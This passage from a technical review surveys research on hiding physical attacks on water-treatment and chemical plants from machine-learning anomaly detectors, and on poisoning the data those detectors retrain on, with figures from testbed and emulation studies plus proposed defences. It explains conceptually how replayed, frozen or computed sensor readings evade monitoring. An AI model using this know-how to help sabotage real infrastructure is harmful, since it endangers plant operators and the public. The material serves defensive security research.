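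The black-box attack also worked on other detectors. Erba and colleagues fed the same falsified BATADAL readings to a convolutional network and to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next. Recall fell from 0.67 to 0.18 on the convolutional network and from 0.63 to 0.12 on the LSTM. The attack works on different models because it moves the data towards a pattern that any model trained on the same plant should have learned.

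The attack also needed little training data. With 5% of the normal BATADAL recordings, about 18 days' worth, the attacker still reduced the original detector's recall to 0.22 on average. For WADI, the study gives conflicting recall figures for the 5% case, 0.24 and 0.50, but a quarter of the data was enough to reduce recall to 0.24. This is lower than the 0.31 reached with all the data, perhaps because the smaller training set made the network generalise better.

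### Why partial replay can raise more alarms

Replaying only some readings can make a disturbance easier to detect. Suppose the attacker in the three-sensor example replays a tank level of 0.20 from the previous day, while the inflow and pump pressure readings stay live. The live readings imply a high tank level, so the network might return 0.75, 0.60 and 0.42. The error would then be about 0.10, more than three times the error without concealment.

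On BATADAL, replaying readings from 25 of the 43 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Recall fell below its original level only when the attacker replayed readings from nearly all the sensors, dropping to 0.25 with 40 sensors and zero with all 43. On WADI, replaying readings from 30 of the 82 sensors raised recall from 0.68 to 0.89.

Erba and colleagues' results show that replaying old readings from only a few sensors can help conceal an attack, although they conclude that replay backfires whenever the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors. On WADI, recall rose only when the attacker replayed between 15 and 60 sensors, and replaying three well-chosen ones lowered it to 0.40. Replaying the sensors of a single controller lowered recall on both BATADAL and WADI, though on WADI only from 0.68 to 0.64. The drop was larger on BATADAL, possibly because the sensors on one controller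 mostly measure the same part of the network, so their old readings still agree with one another. Operators therefore can't count on a replay attack to set off the alarm.

### The live trial on WADI

On the WADI recordings, where readings arrived every second, the black-box network took about 5 milliseconds per time step. The white-box search took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds, so some steps probably took longer than the one second between readings.

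To test the attacks in real time, the researchers installed the detector on WADI itself and trained it on 15 hours of normal operation. It averaged the error over five minutes and received readings from 62 sensors every ten seconds, which gave the white-box search more time. The researchers then manipulated the plant's actuators to reproduce five disturbances from the WADI data set, each lasting between one and 22 minutes. Without concealment, the detector caught four of the five and missed one that lasted ten minutes. With either white-box or black-box concealment, it caught none.

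The trial shows that the calculations can keep pace with a physical process. It is weaker evidence about a real intrusion because the attacker controlled all the sensors and the experimenters simulated the falsification instead of intercepting network messages.

The researchers also left the plant running undisturbed for seven hours, and the detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. That rate is equivalent to about seven false alarms a day. The detector was in alarm for nearly 5% of the seven hours, compared with a false-positive rate of 1% on the recorded data. Seven hours is too short to establish a reliable rate, and the live detector had much less training data than the one tested on recordings. But the difference is an early sign that a detector's performance on a data set may not carry over even to the plant that produced the data.

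### Testing whether a detector has learned the physics

Standard data sets contain few concealment attacks, so a detector can score well without being tested on one. None of BATADAL, SWaT and WADI includes an attack that replays readings from all the sensors, according to Erba's doctoral thesis, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023). Erba and Nils Ole Tippenhauer designed generic concealment tests to find out which properties of a physical process a detector checks. The attacker in these tests knows neither the detector nor the physics of the plant.

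The tests cover three properties of normal data. Spatial consistency means readings taken at the same moment agree. Erba compares it to two cameras filming the same public place. If someone replays old footage on one, the two pictures no longer match. Replaying old readings from only some of the sensors tests this property.

Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from the ones before it. To test it, the researchers replayed old readings from all the sensors in shuffled order. Every set of readings is genuine, but a tank may appear to fill and empty from one moment to the next.

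Statistical consistency means a signal keeps its usual mean and variability. The test for it freezes every reading at its last value before the attack. An intruder could cause this just by blocking new data, because industrial devices commonly treat the last value they received as current.

Erba and Tippenhauer applied the tests to six detectors on BATADAL data. Three were neural networks of the kinds already described. The fourth, an autoregressive model, predicts a sensor's next value from its previous ones and adds up the prediction errors. The fifth, PASAD, measures how far a signal has departed from patterns in its training data. Both examine one sensor at a time, and the researchers ran them on a single pressure sensor. The sixth, SFIG, extracts rules from normal data and raises an alarm when readings break one. The table shows recall when the attacker controlled all the sensors the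 detector used, and includes the earlier black-box attack for comparison.

| Detector | No concealment | Shuffled replay | Frozen readings | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| SFIG | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
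| Convolutional network | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The convolutional network had the highest recall on the original attacks, but almost none when the readings were shuffled or frozen. This failure could not have been predicted from its score on the ordinary benchmark. On all six detectors, at least one of these crude manipulations worked better than the black-box attack, which requires training a neural network. The black-box attack had no effect on PASAD.

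Frozen readings defeated every detector except PASAD. The autoregressive model predicts that a constant signal will stay constant, so its prediction errors vanish. Many of SFIG's rules apply only when something in the plant changes, and frozen readings never trigger them. PASAD flagged the frozen signal because its distribution was unusual, but it missed the shuffled signal, whose individual values were all typical. Blakely's later result with frozen sensors in a sodium loop shows the same kind of weakness.

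Partial replay applies only to the four detectors that examine several sensors together. The neural networks detected it, but SFIG's recall fell to about 0.01 when the attacker replayed four of the 43 sensors.

Erba concludes that no detector withstood all three tests and that the LSTM came closest, withstanding two. This criterion is generous, because Erba counts the LSTM and SFIG as able to detect shuffled replay even though the LSTM lost over 40% of its recall and SFIG about two-thirds. Erba also rebuilt SFIG and the autoregressive model from published descriptions because their code was not available, so the original versions might behave somewhat differently.

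### Attacks that must also satisfy rule checkers

Plants rarely rely on a learned detector alone. Many controllers also run rule checkers, which test readings against relationships engineers worked out in advance. On SWaT, for example, if the level in the first tank is 500 millimetres or lower, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested an attacker who had to get past both defences.

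The attacker is an insider who can alter the data passing between the plant's equipment and its PLCs. The attacker has white-box knowledge of the learned detector, an LSTM that predicts the plant's next state and adds up the prediction errors. For the 23 rules on SWaT, the attacker learns only whether a given set of readings passes.

The attacker calculates how the prediction error responds to each input. To conceal an attack, the attacker shifts all the inputs slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In normal operation, the attacker shifts them in the opposite direction to cause false alarms and try to make operators distrust the detector. The researchers tried changes of 1% and 10% to the sensor values, with and without changes to the reported states of pumps and valves.

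Changing the SWaT sensor values by 1% lowered the detector's recall from 0.86 to 0.53 and its accuracy from 89.4% to 52.4%. Changing them by 10% and also falsifying the pump and valve states lowered accuracy to 28.8%, but the rule checkers caught 88% of these falsified samples. One rule accounted for 71% of the samples they caught, and seven of the 23 rules were never broken.

The attacker then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found so far, to choose pump and valve states that satisfied the rules. The resulting data passed the rule checkers and reduced the detector's accuracy to 39.6%. Jia and colleagues could not repeat this part of the experiment on WADI, which had no rule checker at the time.

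The fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the attacks were concealed. In the final SWaT experiment, the detector still flagged about three-quarters of the attack samples (a recall of 0.76). Its precision was only 0.14, so about six of every seven flagged samples were false alarms, and an operator might well stop trusting it. The smaller change to the sensor values alone did more to hide attacks. It would probably also pass most of the rules, because Jia and colleagues found that the rules depend mainly on the states of pumps and valves.

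The falsification also changed the labels used for scoring. The researchers labeled a sample as an attack if its readings were outside the plant's normal operating ranges, so altering the readings could change the label. The published rates imply that about 60% of the SWaT samples counted as attacks before the falsification, but only about 12% in the final experiment. The accuracy figures before and after were therefore measured on quite different mixtures of attack and normal samples.

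The attacks were also applied to recordings, which cannot show how false values sent to a real PLC could change its control of the plant. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate whether an attacker could use the method to make the plant fail.

### Training on falsified data and combining detectors

Erba and colleagues had argued that adversarial training doesn't apply to a detector that learns only from normal data. To avoid this problem, Jia and colleagues left the detector unchanged and trained separate classifiers to distinguish falsified data from genuine data. They used a small neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Half the samples in each data set were falsified.

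Both classifiers were almost perfect when the training and test data contained the same kind of falsification. On SWaT, they often failed when the kinds differed. A random forest trained on 10% changes to the sensors was 99% accurate on new 10% changes, but only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on 1% changes. Training on 1% changes instead gave 99% accuracy on all four kinds of falsification. On WADI, the random forest was at least 99% accurate in every combination, while the neural network sometimes did no better than chance.

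These results suggest that a defender should train on the smallest falsifications an attacker might use. But the researchers designed their attacks to deceive the LSTM, not the new classifiers, so the results don't show how the classifiers would perform against an attacker who knew about them. The balanced test data also make false alarms look like a smaller problem than they would be in practice. SWaT records readings every second, so even a 1% false-positive rate would produce 864 false flags a day.

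Erba combined two detectors that check different properties. One fits a linear model to the plant's data and adds up the differences between its predictions and the actual tank levels, which checks spatial and temporal consistency. The other raises an alarm when a signal varies less than it ever does in normal operation. The operator gets an alarm if either detector finds a problem.

On BATADAL, this combination had a recall of 0.61 on the original attacks, similar to the fully connected autoencoder. Its recall rose to 1.00 on both frozen and shuffled readings and 0.96 on the black-box attack, so trying to hide a disturbance in these ways made it easier to detect. The false-positive rate was 1% in most tests and about 3% under the black-box attack. The combination also detected partial replay, although its recall fell faster than that of the autoencoders once the attacker controlled 30 or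 more of the 43 sensors.

Replaying every sensor's readings in their original order is still a problem for this defence, because it breaks none of the three properties. Erba's experiments on SWaT tested a linear detector of the same type as the one in the combination, and a full replay reduced the detector's recall from 0.69 to almost zero.

Erba did not test the combination against white-box attackers, arguing that no defence can fully stop them and that the knowledge they need is hard to obtain. In separate experiments with Tippenhauer on SWaT, however, a white-box attack reduced the linear detector's recall from 0.69 to less than 0.05. It changed about three of the 25 signals on average, compared with about 21 for the full replay. The linear detector is the main component of the combination, and it offers little protection against an informed attacker. The experiments did not include the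 check on variability, so they don't show that the complete combination would fail.

Most of the learned detectors in these studies date from 2017 to 2019. Newer designs have not removed the weakness. Chebolu and colleagues (2026) still found vulnerable combinations of sensors in GDN and TranAD, although their data came from a hydraulic rig.

### Authenticated sensor signals

A more direct defence is to stop the attacker from falsifying readings in transit. With authentication, each message carries a cryptographic code that only a device with the right key can produce, so the receiver can reject altered messages. If messages also carry a timestamp or sequence number, the receiver can reject old ones, which prevents simple replay. Erba and colleagues accept that fully authenticated signals would prevent their attack at the plant level, but note that authentication burdens normal operation.

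Many older devices lack the computing power for it, and newer equipment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Erba's thesis also examined how vendors implement OPC UA, a modern industrial protocol with built-in security functions, and concluded that deploying secure systems is often impossible.

An operator who can't protect every sensor could start with the most important ones. But the WADI results show that, even with 80 of the 82 sensors authenticated, the white-box search could still reduce recall from 0.68 to 0.25 if the other two were the ones that suited the attacker best. The choice of sensors therefore matters as much as the number, as it does for meters on a power grid. A robustness test could guide this choice by repeating the attack with different sets of sensors protected.

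Authentication also protects only the path between the two devices that hold the keys. An intruder who has taken over a PLC can make it send false readings with valid codes. Erba and colleagues mention that an intruder could also exploit software flaws in the historian or in the computer that runs the detector. Readings that arrived intact could then be altered before the detector processes them.

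Operators might also detect falsification by making small changes to the plant's control signals and checking whether the sensors respond as expected. Readings replayed from an earlier day would not show that response. Erba and colleagues assumed that the SCADA system only receives data, which excludes such checks from their threat model. Their recall figures therefore apply to a passive detector and don't measure how well the same attacks would work against an operator who probes the plant.

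## Repeating the concealment tests on an emulated network

Apart from the live trial on WADI, the concealment results so far come from recordings that researchers altered. An attacker working on a recording can read and change any value in the plant without delay, and has unlimited time to compute. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues examined how much of this an intruder could achieve on a running network. Four of them also wrote the 2020 benchmark. They first assessed nine published attacks on paper, then ran some on an emulated version of the BATADAL water network.

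### What earlier attackers had to know

An attack is realisable if an intruder could carry it out with the information and access available at each moment. Many detectors predict each reading from a window of earlier ones. Some published attacks are not realisable because a tester working on a recording can change the whole window at once, while an intruder cannot change readings the detector has already received.

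Suppose a detector predicts a tank level by extending a straight line through the last two readings. Both were 0.50, so it predicts 0.50 again. The attacker has switched off a pump, and the next reading is 0.44, an error of 0.06. On a recording, the tester can remove this error by changing the previous reading to 0.47, because the detector then extends the fall from 0.50 to 0.47 and predicts 0.44. In a running plant, the detector has already received the 0.50. The attacker would have to either alter the value stored in the historian, which would make the database inconsistent, or know one step earlier that the level was about to fall to 0.44.

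Erba, Murillo and colleagues found this problem in Jia and colleagues' attack on SWaT, which changes the window of past readings that the LSTM uses. The drop in recall that Jia and colleagues measured therefore shows how sensitive the detector is to small input changes, but an intruder might not be able to reproduce it live. A 2020 attack by Niazazari and Livani on a model that classifies power grid events has the same problem. The model treats a stretch of measurements as an image in which each pixel is one sensor's reading at one moment, and the attacker is allowed to change pixels for moments that have already passed.

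In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues avoided altering past readings by starting the falsification before the physical attack. On SWaT, their attacker needed to compromise an average of only 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors, according to the summary in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026). But to prepare the false readings in time, this attacker needs an accurate model of how the plant will react to the attack, which Erba, Murillo and colleagues consider hard to obtain.

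Anthi and colleagues (2021) and Li and colleagues (2021) also implicitly assume that the attacker can obtain labelled examples of attacks. In both of their attacks, the attacker trains a substitute for the plant's detector on these examples and on labelled examples of normal operation. To collect the attack examples, the attacker would have to attack the plant, which would probably set off the detector. Predicting them is also difficult, because a model fitted to normal data is unlikely to be accurate outside the normal range. The problem did not arise in the experiments because the attacker's training data contained the same physical anomalies as the defender's.

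Five of the nine attacks depended on at least one of these assumptions. The other four were ordinary replay and three methods that Erba and Tippenhauer had helped develop, so the researchers were partly judging their own work. They expected no particular difficulty carrying out the white-box methods, but an intruder would still need to obtain the detector's internals.

### Changing only the newest reading

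A detector can still fail against an attacker who doesn't know future readings. In the white-box experiments in Erba's thesis, the attacker had no such knowledge and could change only the newest reading. In the tank example, this attacker reports 0.50 instead of 0.44. The false value becomes part of the window for the next prediction, and after enough steps the window contains only falsified readings.

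The linear detector's near-total loss of recall on SWaT, described earlier, came from these experiments. The other four detectors did no better:

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| PASAD | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| SFIG | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The support vector machine learns a boundary around normal data and flags whatever falls outside it. To evade SFIG, the attacker changed an average of 2.8 of its 51 signals. Computing the false values took less than 0.4 seconds on average for every detector, within SWaT's one-second interval. The tests still used recordings, and the attacker knew each detector's internals, but the results show that denying the attacker foreknowledge does not by itself make a detector robust.

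Some later benchmarks have adopted part of this restriction. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on SWaT and BATADAL recordings. When two windows overlap, a falsified reading must have the same value in both, and the falsification may change only gradually from one step to the next. The paper's own attack shifts correlated sensors together by a constant amount over a stretch of readings, which might last two minutes. It reduced recall to zero or almost zero on ten of the 14 detectors. The paper lists a support vector machine as one of two detectors that kept some robustness, but that detector was evidently flagging every sample, since its accuracy and precision both fell to 12%, the share of attack samples in the data.

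The attack is still difficult to carry out on a running plant. The attacker tries several shifts on the detector and keeps the one that changes the most verdicts over the whole stretch. A live attacker would have to query the detector unnoticed and, as the method is described, know the rest of the stretch in advance. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the first difficulty and call for research on attacks that need no query access.

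### The emulated plant

The 2024 experiments used DHALSIM, an emulator that connects a hydraulic simulation to an emulated communications network. Virtual PLCs read the simulated sensors, exchange messages in a real industrial protocol and operate the simulated pumps and valves. A false reading sent to a PLC can therefore make it switch a pump, which changes the tank levels and all later readings. The PLCs also report to a SCADA server, where the researchers placed the detector.

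The researchers simulated 51 weeks of normal operation and recorded 39 sensors and actuators. Each week was a separate run with its own random starting levels, water demand and network conditions, including lost and delayed messages. The detector was an open-source autoencoder that several earlier robustness studies had used.

The researchers report eight physical disturbances but list only seven concealed attacks. They modelled the disturbances on BATADAL attacks, and each one drains a tank or fills it until it overflows. They caused some of the disturbances in two ways. To drain Tank 7, for example, the attacker could take over the PLC that controls two pumps and switch them off, or send that PLC a falsely high tank level so that it switched off a pump.

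The tank drained in both cases, but the detector's recall was 0.86 when the attacker took over the PLC and 1.00 when the attacker falsified the level. Recall was higher in the second case because the detector also received the false level, which was outside the normal range. A benchmark that contains only one version of a disturbance can't show this difference.

To hide the disturbances, the attacker sent a second set of false data to the SCADA server. The 25 concealed attacks used three techniques:

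- In ten attacks, the attacker replaced the current readings of one to four signals with earlier ones.
- In another ten, the attacker replayed entire network messages instead of just the readings in them.
- In five, the attacker used the black-box autoencoder from the 2020 study to compute false values for all the signals.

The autoencoder needs all the readings from a time step before it can compute the false ones. The researchers therefore modified the emulator to pause the simulation until the attacker had received and altered those readings. The experiment tests whether the false data reach the detector as intended, but not whether the attacker can compute them fast enough, for which the WADI trial is better evidence.

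### Recall with real network traffic

The table shows the detector's recall for every disturbance except a shorter attack on Tank 1, which ended before the tank overflowed. Recall for that attack was never above 0.01, with or without concealment. Asterisks mark message replays that failed for technical reasons. The number of replayed signals does not apply to the learned attack, which could change every signal. The rows with three replayed signals had no separate unconcealed runs, so they repeat the baselines of the first two rows.

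| Disturbance | Signals replayed | No concealment | Replayed readings | Replayed messages | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 7 drained, PLC taken over | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Tank 7 drained, level falsified | 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Tank 7 drained, PLC taken over | 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83* | – |
| Tank 7 drained, level falsified | 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83* | 0.80 |
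| Tank 1 overflows | 4 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.26* | – |
| Tank 2 overflows, first version | 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 | – |
| Tank 2 overflows, second version | 4 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.05* | 0.11 |
| Tank 4 overflows, level falsified | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – |
| Tank 4 overflows, PLC taken over | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |

The learned attack worked on the emulated network, but its effect varied widely. When the attacker drained Tank 7 by falsifying its level, concealment reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.80. The detector still flagged four out of five attack samples, so an operator would very likely have noticed the attack. In the Tank 2 overflow, recall fell from 0.25 to 0.11. The false-positive rate in that run was 0.05, so the detector flagged samples only about twice as often during the attack as during normal operation.

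Replaying earlier readings made the overflows of Tanks 1 and 2 easier to detect. On Tank 1, recall rose from 0.35 to 0.47. Partial replay had also often made attacks easier to detect in the tests on recordings.

On Tanks 4 and 7, however, replaying a single signal out of 39 lowered recall slightly or moderately. The largest drop, from 1.00 to 0.85, occurred when the attacker had falsified the level of Tank 7. Recall was almost the same (0.86) in the version without a false level. Replay apparently removed the clue created by the false level but left the rest of the disturbance as visible as before. The effect of partial replay therefore depends both on which signals the attacker replays and on what made the disturbance visible.

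### The replay that failed

When the attacker replayed messages for one signal, the results were almost the same as for replayed readings. Replaying messages for three or four signals caused errors in the emulator's communication software. Some signals then showed the earlier readings as planned, while others stayed at an old value.

In all four cases, this accidental mixture hid the disturbance better than a replay that worked as intended. The difference was greatest on Tank 2, where correctly replaying the readings of four signals raised recall from 0.25 to 0.32, but the failed replay lowered it to 0.05. This equals the false-positive rate in the same run, so the detector raised the alarm no more often during the overflow than in normal operation. The failed replay also did better than the learned attack, even though the latter could alter every signal.

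In hindsight, the result fits Erba's earlier tests, in which frozen readings reduced a similar autoencoder's recall to zero. But a tester who replayed the same four signals in recorded data would have seen only the intended replay and concluded that it helps the defender. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes that the concealment studies by Zizzo and colleagues and by Erba and colleagues in 2020 change the reported values but not the timing of the reports. Stale readings are a timing fault, since each was correct when the sensor first sent it.

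Tests on recordings therefore overstate the attacker's abilities if they assume foreknowledge, access to stored data or a supply of labelled attacks. They can also understate the danger, because they leave out network faults that happen to hide a disturbance.

The recall of 0.05 may not hold in a real plant, because the errors came from one software library and other control-centre software might respond by dropping the connection or warning the operator. The autoencoder also uses only process values as input. A detector that monitors network traffic might detect the errors themselves, but the researchers didn't test one.

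### Why the benchmark figures are not comparable

The learned attack reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.80 on the emulated network, a smaller drop than in the 2020 benchmark, where the same attack reduced recall on BATADAL from 0.60 to 0.14. The two experiments differ in too many other respects to conclude that a running network prevents most of the attack's effect.

The benchmark pools the samples from all its attacks into a single recall figure, while the emulation gives a separate figure for each disturbance. Without concealment, these separate figures range from 0.00 to 1.00. A pooled figure of 0.60 could come from an equally wide range, so the benchmark has no figure to compare with the emulation's result for a single tank. The disturbances also differed. The researchers reproduced only some of the BATADAL attacks, often caused them in new ways, and chose a different tank for one.

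The detectors also differed, though they were of the same type. The benchmark version took in 43 signals and had a false-positive rate of 1% before concealment. The emulated version took in 39, and its false-positive rate in the unconcealed runs was between 3% and 9%. A detector that raises the alarm more readily tends to flag more attack samples as well, whether or not the attacker has tried to hide them. Erba, Murillo and colleagues state that they set out to compare ways of attacking and concealing, not to rate the detector's robustness.

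Even within the study, a small difference in recall, such as 0.86 versus 0.85, could be due to chance, because each combination of disturbance and concealment has only one recall figure and random starting levels make the runs differ slightly. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a change from 0.32 to 0.05.

Isolating the network's effect would require running each attack twice on the same emulated disturbance with the same trained detector, once through the network and once by altering the recorded data afterwards. The study's closest comparison is between replayed readings and replayed messages. Both attacks use the same disturbances and signals, and replaying readings behaves much like an offline replay. By this measure, the network made almost no difference when the attacker replayed one signal, but it made a large difference on two of the four disturbances when the attacker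 replayed several.

Other researchers could make the full comparison, because the team published the study's data set in September 2024. The 20.9-gigabyte set contains both the process values and the network traffic of each run, and the team describes it as the first artificial data set to combine the two. SWaT also includes traffic but has no concealed attacks. The original BATADAL data include some concealed attacks, but no traffic.

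The paper has had little direct follow-up so far. Its publication record listed two citations in the bibliographic database Scopus as of May 2026. Work on emulation has continued. *ICS-SimLab* (2025), for example, simulates industrial control systems in software containers, runs cyberattacks on them and records the traffic as training data for detectors.

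## Corrupting the data from which a detector learns

Whereas the attacks described so far change the input to a trained detector, poisoning changes the training data and so what the detector learns to treat as normal. A later attack may then need no concealment. Anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable because they learn to treat everything in their training data as normal.

### Why operators retrain detectors

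Equipment ages and operators change settings, so a plant's readings gradually move away from those the detector learned. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, lists process models "drifting over time" among the risks that operators must manage. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment with two data sets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The data had drifted so much between recordings that a detector trained on the older set was useless. Retraining on recent data solved the problem.

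An attacker can also exploit retraining by gradually shifting what the detector expects. Suppose a detector expects a tank level of 0.50 and raises an alarm when a reading differs from that by more than 0.20. The attacker wants to report a level of 0.15, which would trigger the alarm, so they first report 0.35. That reading passes and joins the training data, and retraining might lower the expected level to 0.42. A reading of 0.25 then passes too, and the next retraining might lower the expected level to 0.33. A reading of 0.15 is now only 0.18 from the expected level and raises no alarm. The true level of 0.50 is 0.17 away and raises no alarm either, so the operator sees no sign that anything has changed.

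Early evidence suggested that a neural network would be hard to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reported that an autoencoder trained on SWaT resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the data set. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported the first successful poisoning of such detectors. The 2022 study extended that work to more data sets and to a simulated plant that reacts to the false readings.

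### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

The attacker in the 2022 study controls a sensor and can make it report any value, but cannot enter the protected network between the PLC and the SCADA system. The PLC and the detector therefore receive the same false value. This attacker is more constrained than the one in Erba and colleagues' concealment tests, who could falsify the detector's data separately. The threat model otherwise favors the attacker, who knows the detector's design and when it retrains. An attacker who didn't know the schedule would have to inject the false data repeatedly.

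The operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the poisoned data must pass the detector. After retraining, the detector must accept both the planned attack and normal data. Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of finding such poisoned data. The simpler one moves the false readings from normal towards the planned attack in the largest steps the detector will accept. The other calculates how a change in the training data would alter the retrained model's error on the planned attack.

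The detector was an autoencoder that monitored three or four signals, each scaled to a range of 1.0. It raised an alarm when the largest error among the signals stayed above a threshold, normally 0.2, for a whole detection window. Unlike an average over all sensors, the largest error doesn't dilute a discrepancy at one of them.

The table shows how many poisoning samples the simpler method needed. Each sample is a stretch of data long enough to cover the signal's natural cycle. The columns give the number of time steps that the autoencoder processes together, and asterisks mark tests with a stricter threshold of 0.1.

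| Planned attack | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT 3: level reading rises gradually* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| SWaT 7: level reading jumps up | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| SWaT 16: level reading falls gradually* | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| SWaT 31: level reading drops* | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| SWaT 32: level reading jumps up | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SWaT 33: level reading jumps up | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
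| SWaT 36: level reading drops | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| BATADAL: level reading drops | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| WADI: level reading falsified | 1 | 2 | 3 | failed |

Both methods failed on attack 16, which makes a tank overflow, whenever the autoencoder processed ten or more steps together. The gradient-based method also failed on attack 31 at every sequence length, and on attack 33 and BATADAL at 30 steps. It succeeded on WADI at 30 steps, where the simpler method failed. A failure here means only that the method found no solution within 300 iterations.

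The gradual attacks were the easiest to hide at the normal threshold. Attacks 3 and 16 needed only one or two samples because a slowly changing false reading produces a small error to begin with, so the researchers repeated them at a threshold of 0.1.

On artificial sine-wave signals, the poisoned data was sometimes much larger than the original training set, which was equivalent to ten samples. The gradient-based method needed between 12 and 85 poisoned samples to hide a change of 0.9, nearly the signal's full range. Kravchik and colleagues see this as some natural robustness, because a long campaign gives operators time to notice and normal drift may undo the poisoning. The SWaT results are less reassuring, because several attacks needed only a few samples.

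The SWaT figures come from recreated attacks, because the researchers didn't know the true sensor values during the recorded ones. They applied the same changes to normal data, so the plant could not react to the false readings, even though the PLC in this threat model receives them.

### What the attacker must know, and how the plant reacts

Tests on artificial signals showed that the success of poisoning depends on the attacker's knowledge of the detector. Poison calculated for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests on a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's error on the planned attack by a comparable amount. The poison transferred better when only the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters during training) differed. In the paper's table, 13 of 16 successful cases carried over to one alternative optimiser and nine to another. Its text gives lower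 rates of 40% and 28%, which are based on 32 successful cases instead of 16.

To include the plant's reaction, the researchers used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 controllers. The attacker falsified one sensor to force a shutdown elsewhere in the plant. The controllers responded to the poison by abruptly changing other signals, which set off the detector. Whether the same falsification shut the plant down also depended on its timing. The plant shut down more easily during poisoned runs, so the poison itself could cause a premature shutdown.

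The researchers had to train additional models to predict how the plant would respond. With these models, all four planned attacks succeeded, after 11, 5, 4 and 4 poisoning samples. The detector had raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack before it was poisoned. Afterward, it raised none for three of the attacks, and its alerts for the fourth came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help. Only the simpler method was stable enough for these experiments. The detector also retrained on recordings of the runs, not while the plant was running.

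Kravchik and colleagues conclude that results on static data don't apply to a plant that reacts. The plant's response made the attacker's task harder but not impossible.

### Three changes to the detector

The researchers propose three defences. One is to lower the threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps and made some attacks fail in their tests. On SWaT, a threshold of 0.05 would still have caused no false positives. But that result covers only 11 days of recordings, and a strict threshold is harder to keep on a plant whose readings drift.

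A second defence is to process more time steps together, which usually increased the number of poisoning samples needed. It cost little accuracy. The F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), fell from 0.846 with one step to 0.824 with 40. (A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60, for example, give an F1 of 0.72.)

This protection depends partly on the detector screening each sample before it joins the training data. When the researchers added all the poison at once without screening, poison calculated for a short sequence usually also worked on detectors that used longer sequences.

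The third defence runs two detectors in parallel, one with a short sequence and one with a long sequence, and raises an alarm if either finds an anomaly. To hide a change of 0.5, the attacker needed eight samples against the short-sequence detector alone, five against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against the pair. The test was fair because the attacker had to satisfy both detectors, but it used only artificial signals and the simpler method, and the attack still succeeded.

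### Contaminated archives and eleven detectors

Many operators train a detector offline, on data exported from the historian. Attack data can then enter the training set without passing through a detector, for instance when someone mislabels an incident, misaligns its start and end times or merges the wrong files. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026), measured the effect on eleven detectors trained on SWaT.

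They contaminated the training data in three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack samples and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack samples closest to the average of the normal data.
- Feature noise adds random errors to some of the normal samples, with a standard deviation of 15% of each signal's own.

The number of affected samples was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 2,800 samples, or 46 minutes of recording. The attacker knew the signals used and the general procedure, but did not optimise the attack against a particular model.

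The table ranks the detectors by their F1 score after training on clean data. The worst score is the clean score minus the largest drop across the twelve combinations of strategy and amount. The false-negative rate is the share of attack samples that a detector misses, or 1 minus recall.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Worst F1 | Clean false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 time steps | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
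| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density of training samples nearby | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Spread of the angles to nearby training samples | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error at one time step | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-closest training sample | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
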